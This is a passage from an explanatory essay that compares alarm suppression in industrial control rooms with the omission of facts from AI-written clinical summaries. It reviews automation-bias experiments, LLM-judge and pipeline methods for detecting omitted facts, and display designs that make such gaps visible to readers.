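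Software can keep an alarm off the operator's main screen by hiding it, so that the operator can still call it up, or by removing it, so that the operator can't see it anywhere. The NRC calls hiding "suppression" and removal "filtering", though it notes that other authors use the words interchangeably. It recommends removing only alarms that demonstrably have no operational significance at the time, and hiding those that are merely redundant or less important. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the current edition of NUREG-0700, does not list the alarm section among those updated.

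Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, went further in *Principles for alarm system design* (2001). It recommends that suppressed alarms be hidden but never removed, because an alarm that is useless as a warning may still contain useful information about the plant. Detailed screens should show every active alarm and mark the suppressed ones. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, suggests that plants that can't afford to rewrite all their alarm logic take the milder step of highlighting unusual alarms after a shutdown, without removing any information.

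Operators can hide alarms too. In WinCC OA, a commercial control system, an operator can "shelve" an alarm until a timer brings it back, according to the system's documentation, *Alarm shelving and suppression*.

Alarm filtering leaves a record. The Norwegian guidance asks for easily available documentation of each alarm's suppression criteria, and for a log that includes the suppressed alarms. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015), the British edition of the international standard, lists performance metrics and an alarm and event log among an alarm system's functions. In the US, the eCFR regulation *Control room management* requires pipeline operators to identify safety-related points with inhibited alarms at least once a month and to verify safety-related setpoints at least once a year.

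### Hits, misses and the threshold

Engineers can score an alarm filter using signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty. Suppose a control room receives 1,000 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and 10 of them need action. A filter shows the operator 200 alarms, including 9 of the 10 that need action.

| | Shown | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs action | 9 (hits) | 1 (miss) | 10 |
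| Needs no action | 191 (false alarms) | 799 (correct rejections) | 990 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The filter shows the operator 90% of the alarms that need action and cuts the number of alarms to read by 80%. Without it, the operator would get an alarm every 43 seconds, which is very likely to be unacceptable under the Norwegian guidance. With it, one arrives every 3.6 minutes, which falls between the guidance's ratings of "likely to be over-demanding" and "manageable". But only 9 of the 200 alarms on the screen need action, so more than 95% of them are still false.

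To change the balance, an engineer can move the threshold. Imagine that the software gives each alarm a score for how likely it is to need action, and shows those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the 10 but also lets through more of the 990. A standard measure of how well the scores separate the two groups is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of needed alarms that the filter shows (0.90 here), $F$ is the share of unneeded alarms that it shows (191/990, or 0.193), and $z$ converts a share into a distance along a bell curve. For this filter $d'$ is about 2.15. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold would have these effects:

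| Share of needed alarms shown | Alarms shown, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 59 |
| 90% | 200 |
| 99% | About 575 |

A better filter would have a higher $d'$ and could catch more important alarms while showing fewer alarms in total. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, and the best setting depends on how bad each error is. Showing all 800 hidden alarms would recover the one miss but add 799 needless checks. If that were the only alternative, it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 799 times as bad as a needless check. A miss at a nuclear plant could be that bad, but the calculation assumes that an operator who has to read 1,000 alarms still notices the important ones.

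### What people do when the alarm stays silent

An operator can also catch a miss by watching the instruments. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether people still watch the instruments when software monitors them too. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details.

Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events.

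Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these results as 41% and 3%. Automation researchers call these misses omission errors. In a summary, the omission is the missing fact, and the omission error is the reader's failure to act on it.

The students did not assume the aid was infallible. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 without it. Whether the aid was worth having would depend on how serious the six events it did not announce were.

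In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students. Some worked with a partner, some had training on this error, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors. The "Verify" prompt was unlikely to reduce them because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, argue that terms such as "over-reliance" make people more likely to choose training as the remedy, although training doesn't address all the causes.

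The participants were students using a simulator for course credit, and trained pilots may watch their instruments more closely. People may also be able to learn to catch a machine's misses, since participants in another experiment caught nearly all of them.

That experiment used the researcher Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who had to keep a target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range 40 times over 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right only 60% of the time. The researchers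 told those two groups which kind of error to expect.

One of the imperfect alarms missed 32 of the 40 failures, and students using it caught about 95% of those. When it did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). They had stopped assuming that silence meant there was no failure, but they still trusted the alarm when it sounded.

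The other alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Students wrongly agreed with about 35% of these false alarms and took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one. They detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm at all. False alarms also weakened reliance. Even while their alarm was silent, these students tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect in eye movements, as frequent false alarms drew people's attention back to the gauges. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had about eight students.

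Skitka's students overlooked 41% of the events their aid missed, compared with about 5% for Dixon and colleagues' students. The tasks differed, but so did what the students knew. Dixon and colleagues' students expected the aid to miss events, saw it do so constantly, and were shown after every trial whether they had been right. Skitka's students had an aid that was usually right and missed only six events in over an hour.

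A reader with a good AI summary is more like Skitka's students. Believing a statement in the summary is a form of compliance, and assuming that an unmentioned problem doesn't exist is a form of reliance. A reader who catches an invented statement may trust the next one less. But nothing alerts the reader when a summary leaves out a drug allergy, so they may never learn to rely less on what summaries leave unmentioned.

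### Comparing the two

A plant may have thousands of alarms, but someone has defined every one, so engineers can review the whole list before the plant starts up. Nobody can list in advance every fact that a patient might mention. A hospital can require certain items in a summary, but that won't cover unexpected facts such as the displaced biopsy clip in Boston.

An operator also either sees a whole alarm or doesn't see it, whereas a summary can keep part of a fact, as when a scribe recorded half of a maximum paracetamol dose. The closest equivalent in a control room is a shared alarm such as "Pump Trouble", which can stand for several different faults. The NRC recommends limiting shared alarms and letting the operator look up which fault triggered one.

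Whether a hidden alarm counts as a miss depends mainly on the plant. Under the Norwegian guidance, every alarm must require a response from the operator, whose tasks the designers have analysed. Whether an omission from a summary counts as a miss depends much more on the reader. A note that serves a follow-up doctor well can be nearly useless to a benefits assessor. A filter can therefore have one miss rate for its intended operator, but a summary's omission rate differs for each kind of reader.

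The records differ too. After an accident, an investigator can search the alarm log, find the tenth alarm among the 800 hidden ones, and read the rule that hid it. An AI summary comes with no log of what it left out and no rule that explains why.

Alarm engineers can also adjust a setpoint and predict roughly what will happen. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary AI summary is its length, but a longer summary may just contain more padding. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, show that a summary can have a proper threshold if it consists of sentences copied from the source. Their software scores every sentence for importance and keeps those above a cut-off $\hat{q}$. To set the cut-off, they use documents in which the important sentences are already marked, and the result comes with a guarantee:

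$$P\left(\frac{|y \cap y^*|}{|y^*|} \ge \beta\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $y^*$ is the set of important sentences in a new document, and $y$ is the set of sentences the summary keeps. The user chooses $\beta$, the share of important sentences to keep, and $\alpha$, the acceptable risk that the summary keeps less than that share.

Suppose a hospital has 100 documents with the important sentences marked, and wants to keep every important sentence ($\beta = 1$) at least 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.1$). For each document, the software finds the highest cut-off that would still keep every important sentence. It then sorts the 100 cut-offs and uses the tenth lowest. A new document of the same kind then has a just over 90% chance of keeping all its important sentences.

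This is equivalent to an alarm threshold, but someone has to mark the important sentences first, and new documents must resemble the marked ones. Even then, up to one summary in ten can fall short, with no sign of which one. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that readers with different needs, such as a doctor and an administrator, could each mark the documents and get their own threshold.

The threshold may also leave little room for shortening. In a collection of short doctor–patient conversations, a language model marked 81% of the sentences as important, so even a perfect scoring method that kept them all could cut only 19%. Copied sentences can read badly, and if a second model rewrites them to flow better, the guarantee no longer holds. Most AI summaries are newly written text, so they don't have this kind of threshold.

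Finally, an operator looking at a quiet screen knows that the software may be hiding alarms, and can open the list of hidden ones or check the gauges. But nothing prompts the reader of a summary to look for a missing fact, because the sentences follow on from each other with or without it, as they did in the referral letter that left out warfarin.

### Where the contrast weakens

Some of these differences depend on which records people keep. If a clinic saves the transcript, an auditor can compare it with the note and count the omissions, as Draper and colleagues did with seven scribes. Unlike an alarm log, the transcript doesn't mark which facts the software left out. The auditor also has to judge which omissions mattered, but an alarm log requires that kind of judgement too. The worked example stated that 10 alarms needed action. In a real plant, someone would have to go through the log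 to decide that, and two engineers might not agree on all 10.

Alarm systems also miss events that nobody defined an alarm for. If a pipe support rusts and gives way in a part of the plant with no sensor, the log will show no hidden alarm because no alarm was defined. The filter can still have a 90% hit rate, since that figure covers only the events that somebody thought to monitor. An unexpected fact in a consultation poses much the same problem, and the log doesn't help there either.

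Silence from an alarm system can also mislead, because it may mean that nothing is wrong, that a rule has hidden an alarm, or that the system itself has failed. In 1993 the NRC issued a notice titled "Unrecognized Loss of Control Room Annunciators", about operators who didn't know that their alarm panels had stopped working. In its guidelines, the NRC now asks for alarm systems that promptly report their own failures.

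Some AI products filter information instead of summarising it. Suppose a clinic's software sorts patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". This is a filter, even if a language model does the sorting. Each message stays whole, and the routine pile is a record of what the software held back, so the clinic can count the urgent messages in it. If the software instead writes one paragraph about the day's messages, it can omit a patient's chest pain and leave no record of the omission. A clinic that needs to know how often it misses urgent messages would do better to sort all its messages first and then summarise each one.

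### What summaries can borrow from control rooms

A fact left out of a summary is like a hidden alarm if the reader can still open the source, and like a removed alarm if the organisation has deleted the source, as NHS England's guidance allows after sign-off. The NRC's standard for alarms would allow removal only if everything left out demonstrably had no significance for later readers, and nobody signing a note can know that. There are good reasons to delete recordings of private conversations, so this standard alone isn't enough to decide whether to delete them, but it does show that deletion risks losing information later readers need.

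Written rules also carry over, but only partly. An organisation can write down whom a summary is for and what it must contain, and record who changed the prompt or the model, when and why. The Norwegian guidance suggests requiring the same record whenever someone changes an alarm limit. A written rule for summaries is weaker than a suppression rule because a language model may not follow it. Each change therefore also needs a test on documents with known contents.

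The same guidance forbids suppressing an alarm based on an unreliable signal. A scribe could follow a similar rule by keeping any answer that the speech recognition transcribed with low confidence and marking it as unclear. Both the NRC and the Norwegian regulator also describe alarms that sound when an expected event doesn't happen. The equivalent for a summary could be a warning that the consultation included a prescription but the note has no allergy status. Like any other alarm, this warning works only for items that somebody has listed.

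Hospitals could also copy the monthly pipeline check by comparing a random sample of summaries with their sources. The sample would have to be large enough to be likely to include a summary with a serious omission. If 5% of summaries had one, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 would include none about 5% of the time.

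## Can a second model find what the first left out?

A hospital can estimate how often omissions occur by comparing a random sample of summaries with their sources, but this leaves most summaries unchecked. A second language model could check every summary, often for a few cents each. Developers already use such models, called LLM judges, to compare a summary with its source and flag errors. Judges are much better at finding invented or altered statements than at finding omissions. Several newer methods find omissions better, but nearly all need some way to decide which facts matter.

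### Why absence is hard to check

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the task by giving 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The models didn't have to judge which lines were important, and a short conventional program could have done the task perfectly.

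The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% overall but only 30.9% on code. In a separate test, models had to find foreign lines that the researchers had inserted. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 99.5% on lines inserted into poems, but only 30.2% on lines deleted from them.

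Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular parts of its input as it writes. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves the model nothing to draw on. When they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a person too. The markers aren't a practical remedy, since someone checking a clinical note doesn't know where the gaps are.

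These models date from early 2025, and current ones probably do much better at this exercise. But checking a clinical note is harder, because the note rewords the conversation and is meant to leave out most of it.

### Building notes with a known omission

Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes in August 2026, and needed notes whose omissions they already knew. Researchers often treat a clinician's reference note as complete and score other notes against it, so the team first checked whether reference notes are complete. They used a language model to compare 98 of them, from two public collections, with transcripts of the same consultations.

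All 98 notes had at least one discrepancy that could affect the patient's care. Notes averaged 10.7 of these discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones. The 100% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a single model applied a strict standard and the first collection's notes are deliberately brief. But even if half of the discrepancies were unfounded, a typical note would still have several. A scribe scored against such a note is not penalized for omitting a fact that the clinician also omitted, and may be penalized for including it.

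Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts. One model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, other models checked the list, and the team used the list to repair the clinician's note. To test the listing step, they ran it on 30 consultations they had written themselves. The checking models rejected three of the resulting lists, and the other 27 contained 646 of the 650 facts the researchers had listed for those consultations.

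They then made 500 flawed copies of the repaired notes, each with one planted error. In 298 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered a statement. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

### Eight ways to ask a judge

The team tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same OpenAI model. The versions covered every combination of three choices:

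- the judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note lacks anything important
- it answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10
- it answers once, or eight times with the answers combined

Each judge scored both the flawed note and its repaired original. The main measure is

$$P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{original}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{original}})$$

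Each judge's score is how often it rates the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The eight judges scored from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Even those scores overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has no perfect copy of a note to compare it with. The table shows how often three of the judges flagged a note without one.

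| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Repaired notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Telling the judge to look for missing facts mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. The instruction lowered the judge's threshold for flagging a note but hardly improved its ability to tell the two kinds apart. The second judge in the table has a $d'$, the measure of that ability, of only about 0.3.

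Rewording the prompt helped a little. In its own products, the researchers' company, Composo, used a judge whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the repaired notes. The team also used software that rewrites a prompt, tests it and keeps changes that raise the score, but the improvements disappeared on new notes.

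The judges in these results had to answer without reasoning first. When one of them was allowed to reason, its score rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the omissions. A judge using Google's Gemini, with one of the same plain prompts, flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the repaired ones. Gemini could not run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning or from the model. "Near chance" therefore describes how one model did on a quick, open question, and doesn't apply to every LLM judge. Omissions were still harder to detect than commission errors under all of these settings.

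### List the facts, then check each one

An omission gives the judge nothing to look up. Fox and colleagues got around this by first making a list of things to look up:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
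4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The software checks about 38 narrow questions, such as whether the note records the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, rather than the general question of whether anything is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the repaired notes.

The fourth step flags a note if any critical fact is absent. On a subset of the notes, this caught 20.6% of those with omissions, while flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts caught 7.6%, with the same number of false alarms. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share by less than 3 percentage points, and good notes differ from each other by that much anyway.

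The second version used one of the prompts written by the prompt-rewriting software, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each. This prompt had achieved little under the low-compute settings, which left the judge no room to carry out the instruction. With room to reason, it was the best detector in the study. The judge scored each note from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged a note if at least two of three runs scored it below 10.

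| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Repaired notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both versions have a $d'$ of about 1.2, a large improvement on 0.3, but they still miss most omissions. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, of which 150 have an omission, roughly the share in the census of three scribes. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 60 notes, 37 of them correctly. The other 940 would include 113 with an omission, or 12%. A doctor who assumed an unflagged note was complete would be wrong almost as often as without the check, when 15% of notes have an omission. The single prompt would flag 108 notes, about half of them correctly, and leave omissions in 11%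 of the rest.

If the pipeline also flags missing facts graded as supporting, detection rises to 59.0%. However, the pipeline then flags 35.7% of the repaired notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

### Facts that survive under another heading

The pipeline and the single prompt both fail when the fact also appears elsewhere in the note, as with the abnormal examination finding that remained only in the clinician's impression. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

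In 55 of the 61 such notes in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. A model could then look up whether the examination section contains the finding.

### Does the repair work on real notes?

The pipeline works much as the researchers built their test, so its advantage could come partly from that resemblance. To check this, they had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed. The physician didn't know which method had produced which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This is encouraging, but the physician was one of the paper's authors. The same physician also graded ten of the facts that had triggered flags. The pipeline had classified all ten as critical, while the physician rated only one critical at first, and six after seeing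 more context.

A harder test used 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had an omission confirmed in the census, and 174 had no confirmed error of any kind. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out many facts, so both methods found far more to flag than in notes with one planted omission.

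Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the census excluded arguable cases. Even so, a clinic could not use either threshold as it stands. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight original judges caught 29.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, so the benefit on real notes is mainly fewer false alarms. The pipeline's flags were still informative, since 34 of the 45 correctly flagged notes had a flag naming the same missing fact the census had confirmed.

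The pipeline needs a separate check for invented details, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still describe an examination that never happened.

### Weighing facts by diagnosis

Listing facts and checking each one is an older idea. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, used it to score summaries of the history a patient gives. Their software lists the facts in a conversation, finds those that the summary lacks, and weighs each by its bearing on a list of possible diagnoses that a language model draws up. The total for a summary is

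$$\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omissions}} \max\left(i_f,\; u_f^0, \ldots, u_f^k\right)$$

Here $i_f$ is the fact's general importance, which is 1 if the fact is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. Each $u_f$ is 1 divided by the number of facts that point for or against a diagnosis in the same way. If only one fact does so, its $u_f$ is 1, even if the diagnosis is unlikely.

In one example, a summary for a woman with fatigue omits low haemoglobin (weighted 1), slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three minor facts (0.1 each), including a trip to the mountains of Vermont. The weights total 1.8. If her doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry, the trip could become critical. The weights therefore depend on whether the model identifies the right diagnoses.

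### Learning from past summaries

Lin and colleagues trained their detector, OmitEHR, on summaries that clinicians had written. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence of the record by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a much smaller model learned to predict those labels from the sentence's wording, its place in the record and the text around it.

For a new record with sentences $\mathcal{S}$ and an AI-written summary $\hat{B}$, the candidate omissions are

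$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \text{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{\,s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0\,\}$$

The small model scores sentences for salience, $f_{\text{sal}}$, and a large language model rates the coverage, $f_{\text{cov}}$, of only the top $K$. The study set $K$ to 100. Across 25 test summaries, a quarter of the sentences checked had a coverage of 0, which gave about 25 candidate omissions per summary.

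The expensive model reads 100 sentences however long the record is, so a check took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13. Having a large model judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

Two clinicians reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of the 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the method that used a large model throughout. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the other method. The two methods did about equally well on their highest-ranked candidate.

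The review measured how many of the flags were right, but not how many omissions the software missed, because nobody read the full records to count them. That number could be large, because only the 100 top-ranked sentences can become candidates, and in a larger test the top 100 contained only about 52% of the sentences labelled as salient. Hospital notes are repetitive, so the cut-off probably excludes a smaller share of distinct facts. Raising $K$ to 200 would include about 76% of the salient sentences, for roughly twice the model cost.

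It is also unclear whether the small model judges importance better than a large one, though its lower cost is easier to establish. It predicted GPT-5-mini's labels better, but it had been trained on labels from that model. When Lin and colleagues used clinicians' labels for 300 sentences instead, the large model scored slightly higher (0.857 against 0.820), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The blinded review is better evidence for OmitEHR, but it covers only 25 summaries from one hospital.

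### Setting a limit on missed omissions

Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to let a hospital choose in advance how many omissions it will tolerate, which none of these other methods does. A language model scores every source sentence for importance and for absence from the summary, and the software highlights sentences that pass a threshold on both. The software sets the two thresholds together, using documents with known omissions. With the study's settings, the hospital can be 95% confident that the average share of omissions left unhighlighted is at most 15%.

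Like Kuwahara and colleagues' guarantee for copied summaries, this one holds on average and can fail badly for a single patient. It can also require a lot of reading. The software highlighted 29% of the transcript for consultations. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it highlighted about 236 of 359 sentences, and a doctor who has time to read two-thirds of the record has little need for a summary.

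In 75 reviews, clinicians themselves found 50.4% of omissions without the software's highlights and 60.3% with them. The rise to 79.0% emphasised in the paper's abstract appears to include omissions that the software highlighted but the clinicians did not report. If so, clinicians overlooked or dismissed many of the highlighted omissions.

The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. GPT-5 decided which sentences were important, using a human-written summary as a guide. Fox and colleagues audited reference notes from one of the collections it labelled and found discrepancies in every note they checked. If the human writer left out an important fact, GPT-5 may have labelled it unimportant, and the guarantee would not cover it.

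### Changing the source instead of reading the summary

Without asking a judge, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures how much the probability a language model gives the existing summary drops. In one example, a speaker says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, and the edited source says two thirds. A summary that says "nearly three quarters" no longer fits the source, so the model should give it a lower probability. A summary that says "a large share" fits both versions about equally well.

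For a summary $S$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) and a source $X$, the average log-probability is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

and the effect of the change is $\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X_{\text{changed}})$. With invented numbers, the precise summary might fall from −1.20 to −1.32, so that $\Delta$ is 0.12, while the vague one falls from −1.25 to −1.26, so that $\Delta$ is 0.01. A small $\Delta$ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

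The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included the fact and the other omitted it. They measured how often a summary with the omission got a higher omission score than one without it, so guessing would again score 0.5. With up to three replacements for each fact, four open models scored between 0.764 and 0.825. The best alternative they tried, which checks whether the summary's text implies the fact, scored 0.640.

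However, much of the signal comes from shared wording. If the researchers change "simple" to "straightforward" in the source, the meaning stays the same, but the summary's probability can still fall. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewording, the scores dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. This is a serious weakness when the method is applied to AI summaries, which usually reword their sources. The method also needs a model with accessible token probabilities, and someone has to choose the fact to test.

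EmbedKDECheck, a detector built by Oukelmoun and colleagues, relies on word meanings more directly. It represents each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together, and flags source words that are far from every word in the summary. If a report says a patient had a hepatectomy (an operation to remove part of the liver) and no infection, but the summary mentions only surgery, the detector should flag both "hepatectomy" and "infection". The software runs on an ordinary computer, so a hospital can keep its records on site.

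One method for detecting omissions reached an F1 of 0.91 on artificial French medical reports, but the test was easy because the researchers had created the omissions by deleting about half of each report's sentences before a model summarised it. When Karkehabadi and colleagues tried their own English version on summaries that were missing only one fact, it scored 0.501, no better than guessing.

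### What each method assumes about importance

The methods differ most in how they decide that a fact matters.

| Method | Basis for treating a fact as important |
|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues' pipeline | A model applies a written rubric about what the next clinician might do |
| Schumacher and colleagues | The fact bears on a possible diagnosis |
| Lin and colleagues | Clinicians included similar sentences in past summaries |
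| Bedi and colleagues | A model's judgement, with thresholds set on labels guided by human summaries |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | The user chooses the fact |
| Oukelmoun and colleagues | None; any source word far from the summary's words counts |

A benefits assessor needs to know that the invented patient with sciatica has a daughter who helps her wash and dress, but most of the detectors would probably not flag the omission. The pipeline flags only critical facts, and its rubric grades social context as supporting unless an immediate action depends on it. Schumacher and colleagues' method would probably give the fact a low weight because it does little to separate one diagnosis from another. OmitEHR would rank it low if clinicians rarely wrote such things down.

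COVERAGE-TRACE could test for the omission, but only if someone already knew to ask about the daughter. EmbedKDECheck might flag the word "daughter", along with many unneeded words from small talk.

The pipeline would be the easiest of these to adapt, because its definition of importance is written in plain language. A clinic could change the first step to list facts about daily life, and could write a second rubric about what an assessor might decide. The clinic would need new tests to set the threshold and would have to run the check while it still had the transcript.

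## What makes gaps visible to the reader?

An automated detector checks a summary after a model has written it. Developers can also change the summary, or the screen that displays it, to help readers notice what is missing.

### Links to the source

If each statement in a summary links to its source, readers can quickly check whether a dose is wrong, but they get no link for a fact the summary omits.

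Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for people checking AI output. They asked 162 members of the US public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

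| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | About 91% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | About 84% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | About 98% | About 41% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's figures for accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

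Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups (81% to 86%), but people who read the explanations missed most of the wrong answers. They could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the others, with a rough $d'$ of 1.8 compared with 1.9 for the paragraphs and 2.0 for the full article. The explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any answer. This may be partly because the prompt instructed the model to justify each answer, while participants had heard that a different AI would check it.

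The study can't show how well people notice a missing answer, because every question had an answer on the screen. Links are a poor fit for omissions because the software chose paragraphs by searching the article for words from the answer and the question's label, and when a fact is omitted, there is no answer to search with. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more key information. Links could therefore make omissions harder to notice if readers look only at the linked passages.

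A display could use the links to grey out every sentence in the source that the summary cites, leaving the reader to skim the rest. This would work better for a ten-minute consultation than for a hospital record, where most sentences don't belong in a summary and the reader would still have to skim them.

### Fields for absent items

A required field for blood thinners would let the surgeon tell apart the two identical referral letters, only one of which was for a patient on warfarin. The surgeon would know to ask about blood thinners if the field read "not discussed", whereas "none" would mean that somebody had already asked.

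Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, built a training tool of this kind at the University of California, Los Angeles. It listens as a surgical team hands a patient over to intensive care, and works in three steps:

1. Software transcribes the conversation.
2. A language model fills in a form based on the hospital's handoff checklist, and enters "N/A" for anything it can't find.
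3. Ordinary code compares the form with a master list of 38 items and displays the empty ones as "not discussed".

The third step involves no language model, so it can't overlook an item on the list. It mostly reveals gaps in the conversation rather than in the summary. If nobody mentioned the patient's blood loss, the note hasn't omitted it, but intensive care staff still need the figure. The list appears as soon as the discussion ends, when the people who know the answer may still be in the room.

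The second step is less reliable. Two of the researchers read five scripted handoffs aloud and found 18 errors in the resulting notes, including five omissions. In one case, the note left out the team's discussion of blood loss. The tool lists empty fields as "not discussed", so the screen would wrongly show that the subject never came up. The team could correct that at once, but a nurse reading the note that night could not. "Not found in the transcript" would be a safer label.

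Jalilian and colleagues then had ten pairs of medical students and first-year doctors try the tool. Because the trainees followed their scripts closely, their handoffs were nearly complete anyway, so the study couldn't test whether the tool made handoffs more complete. On average, they gave 3.9 out of 5 to the statement that the note and the list helped them see strengths and weaknesses in their communication.

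Like the lists of hidden alarms that operators can call up, these fields cover only items that somebody defined in advance.

### Prompts written for one purpose

The form in the handoff tool works only because the prompt describes one task in detail. That prompt also includes a rule to use the most recent statement when two conflict. A scribe with that rule might have recorded the wrist brace instead of the thumb splint that the clinician had just withdrawn.

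Jalilian and colleagues did not test a general prompt for comparison, so their study doesn't show how many omissions the special prompt prevented. The earlier studies of intensive care notes and customer-service calls suggest that the benefit ranges from considerable to small.

A summary prompted for one purpose can omit information that other readers need, so it could state its purpose and what it leaves out at the top, for example "written for the intensive care team; home circumstances not covered". A caseworker who later received it would then know not to assume there were no problems at home just because the summary mentioned none.

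### Scribes that can see

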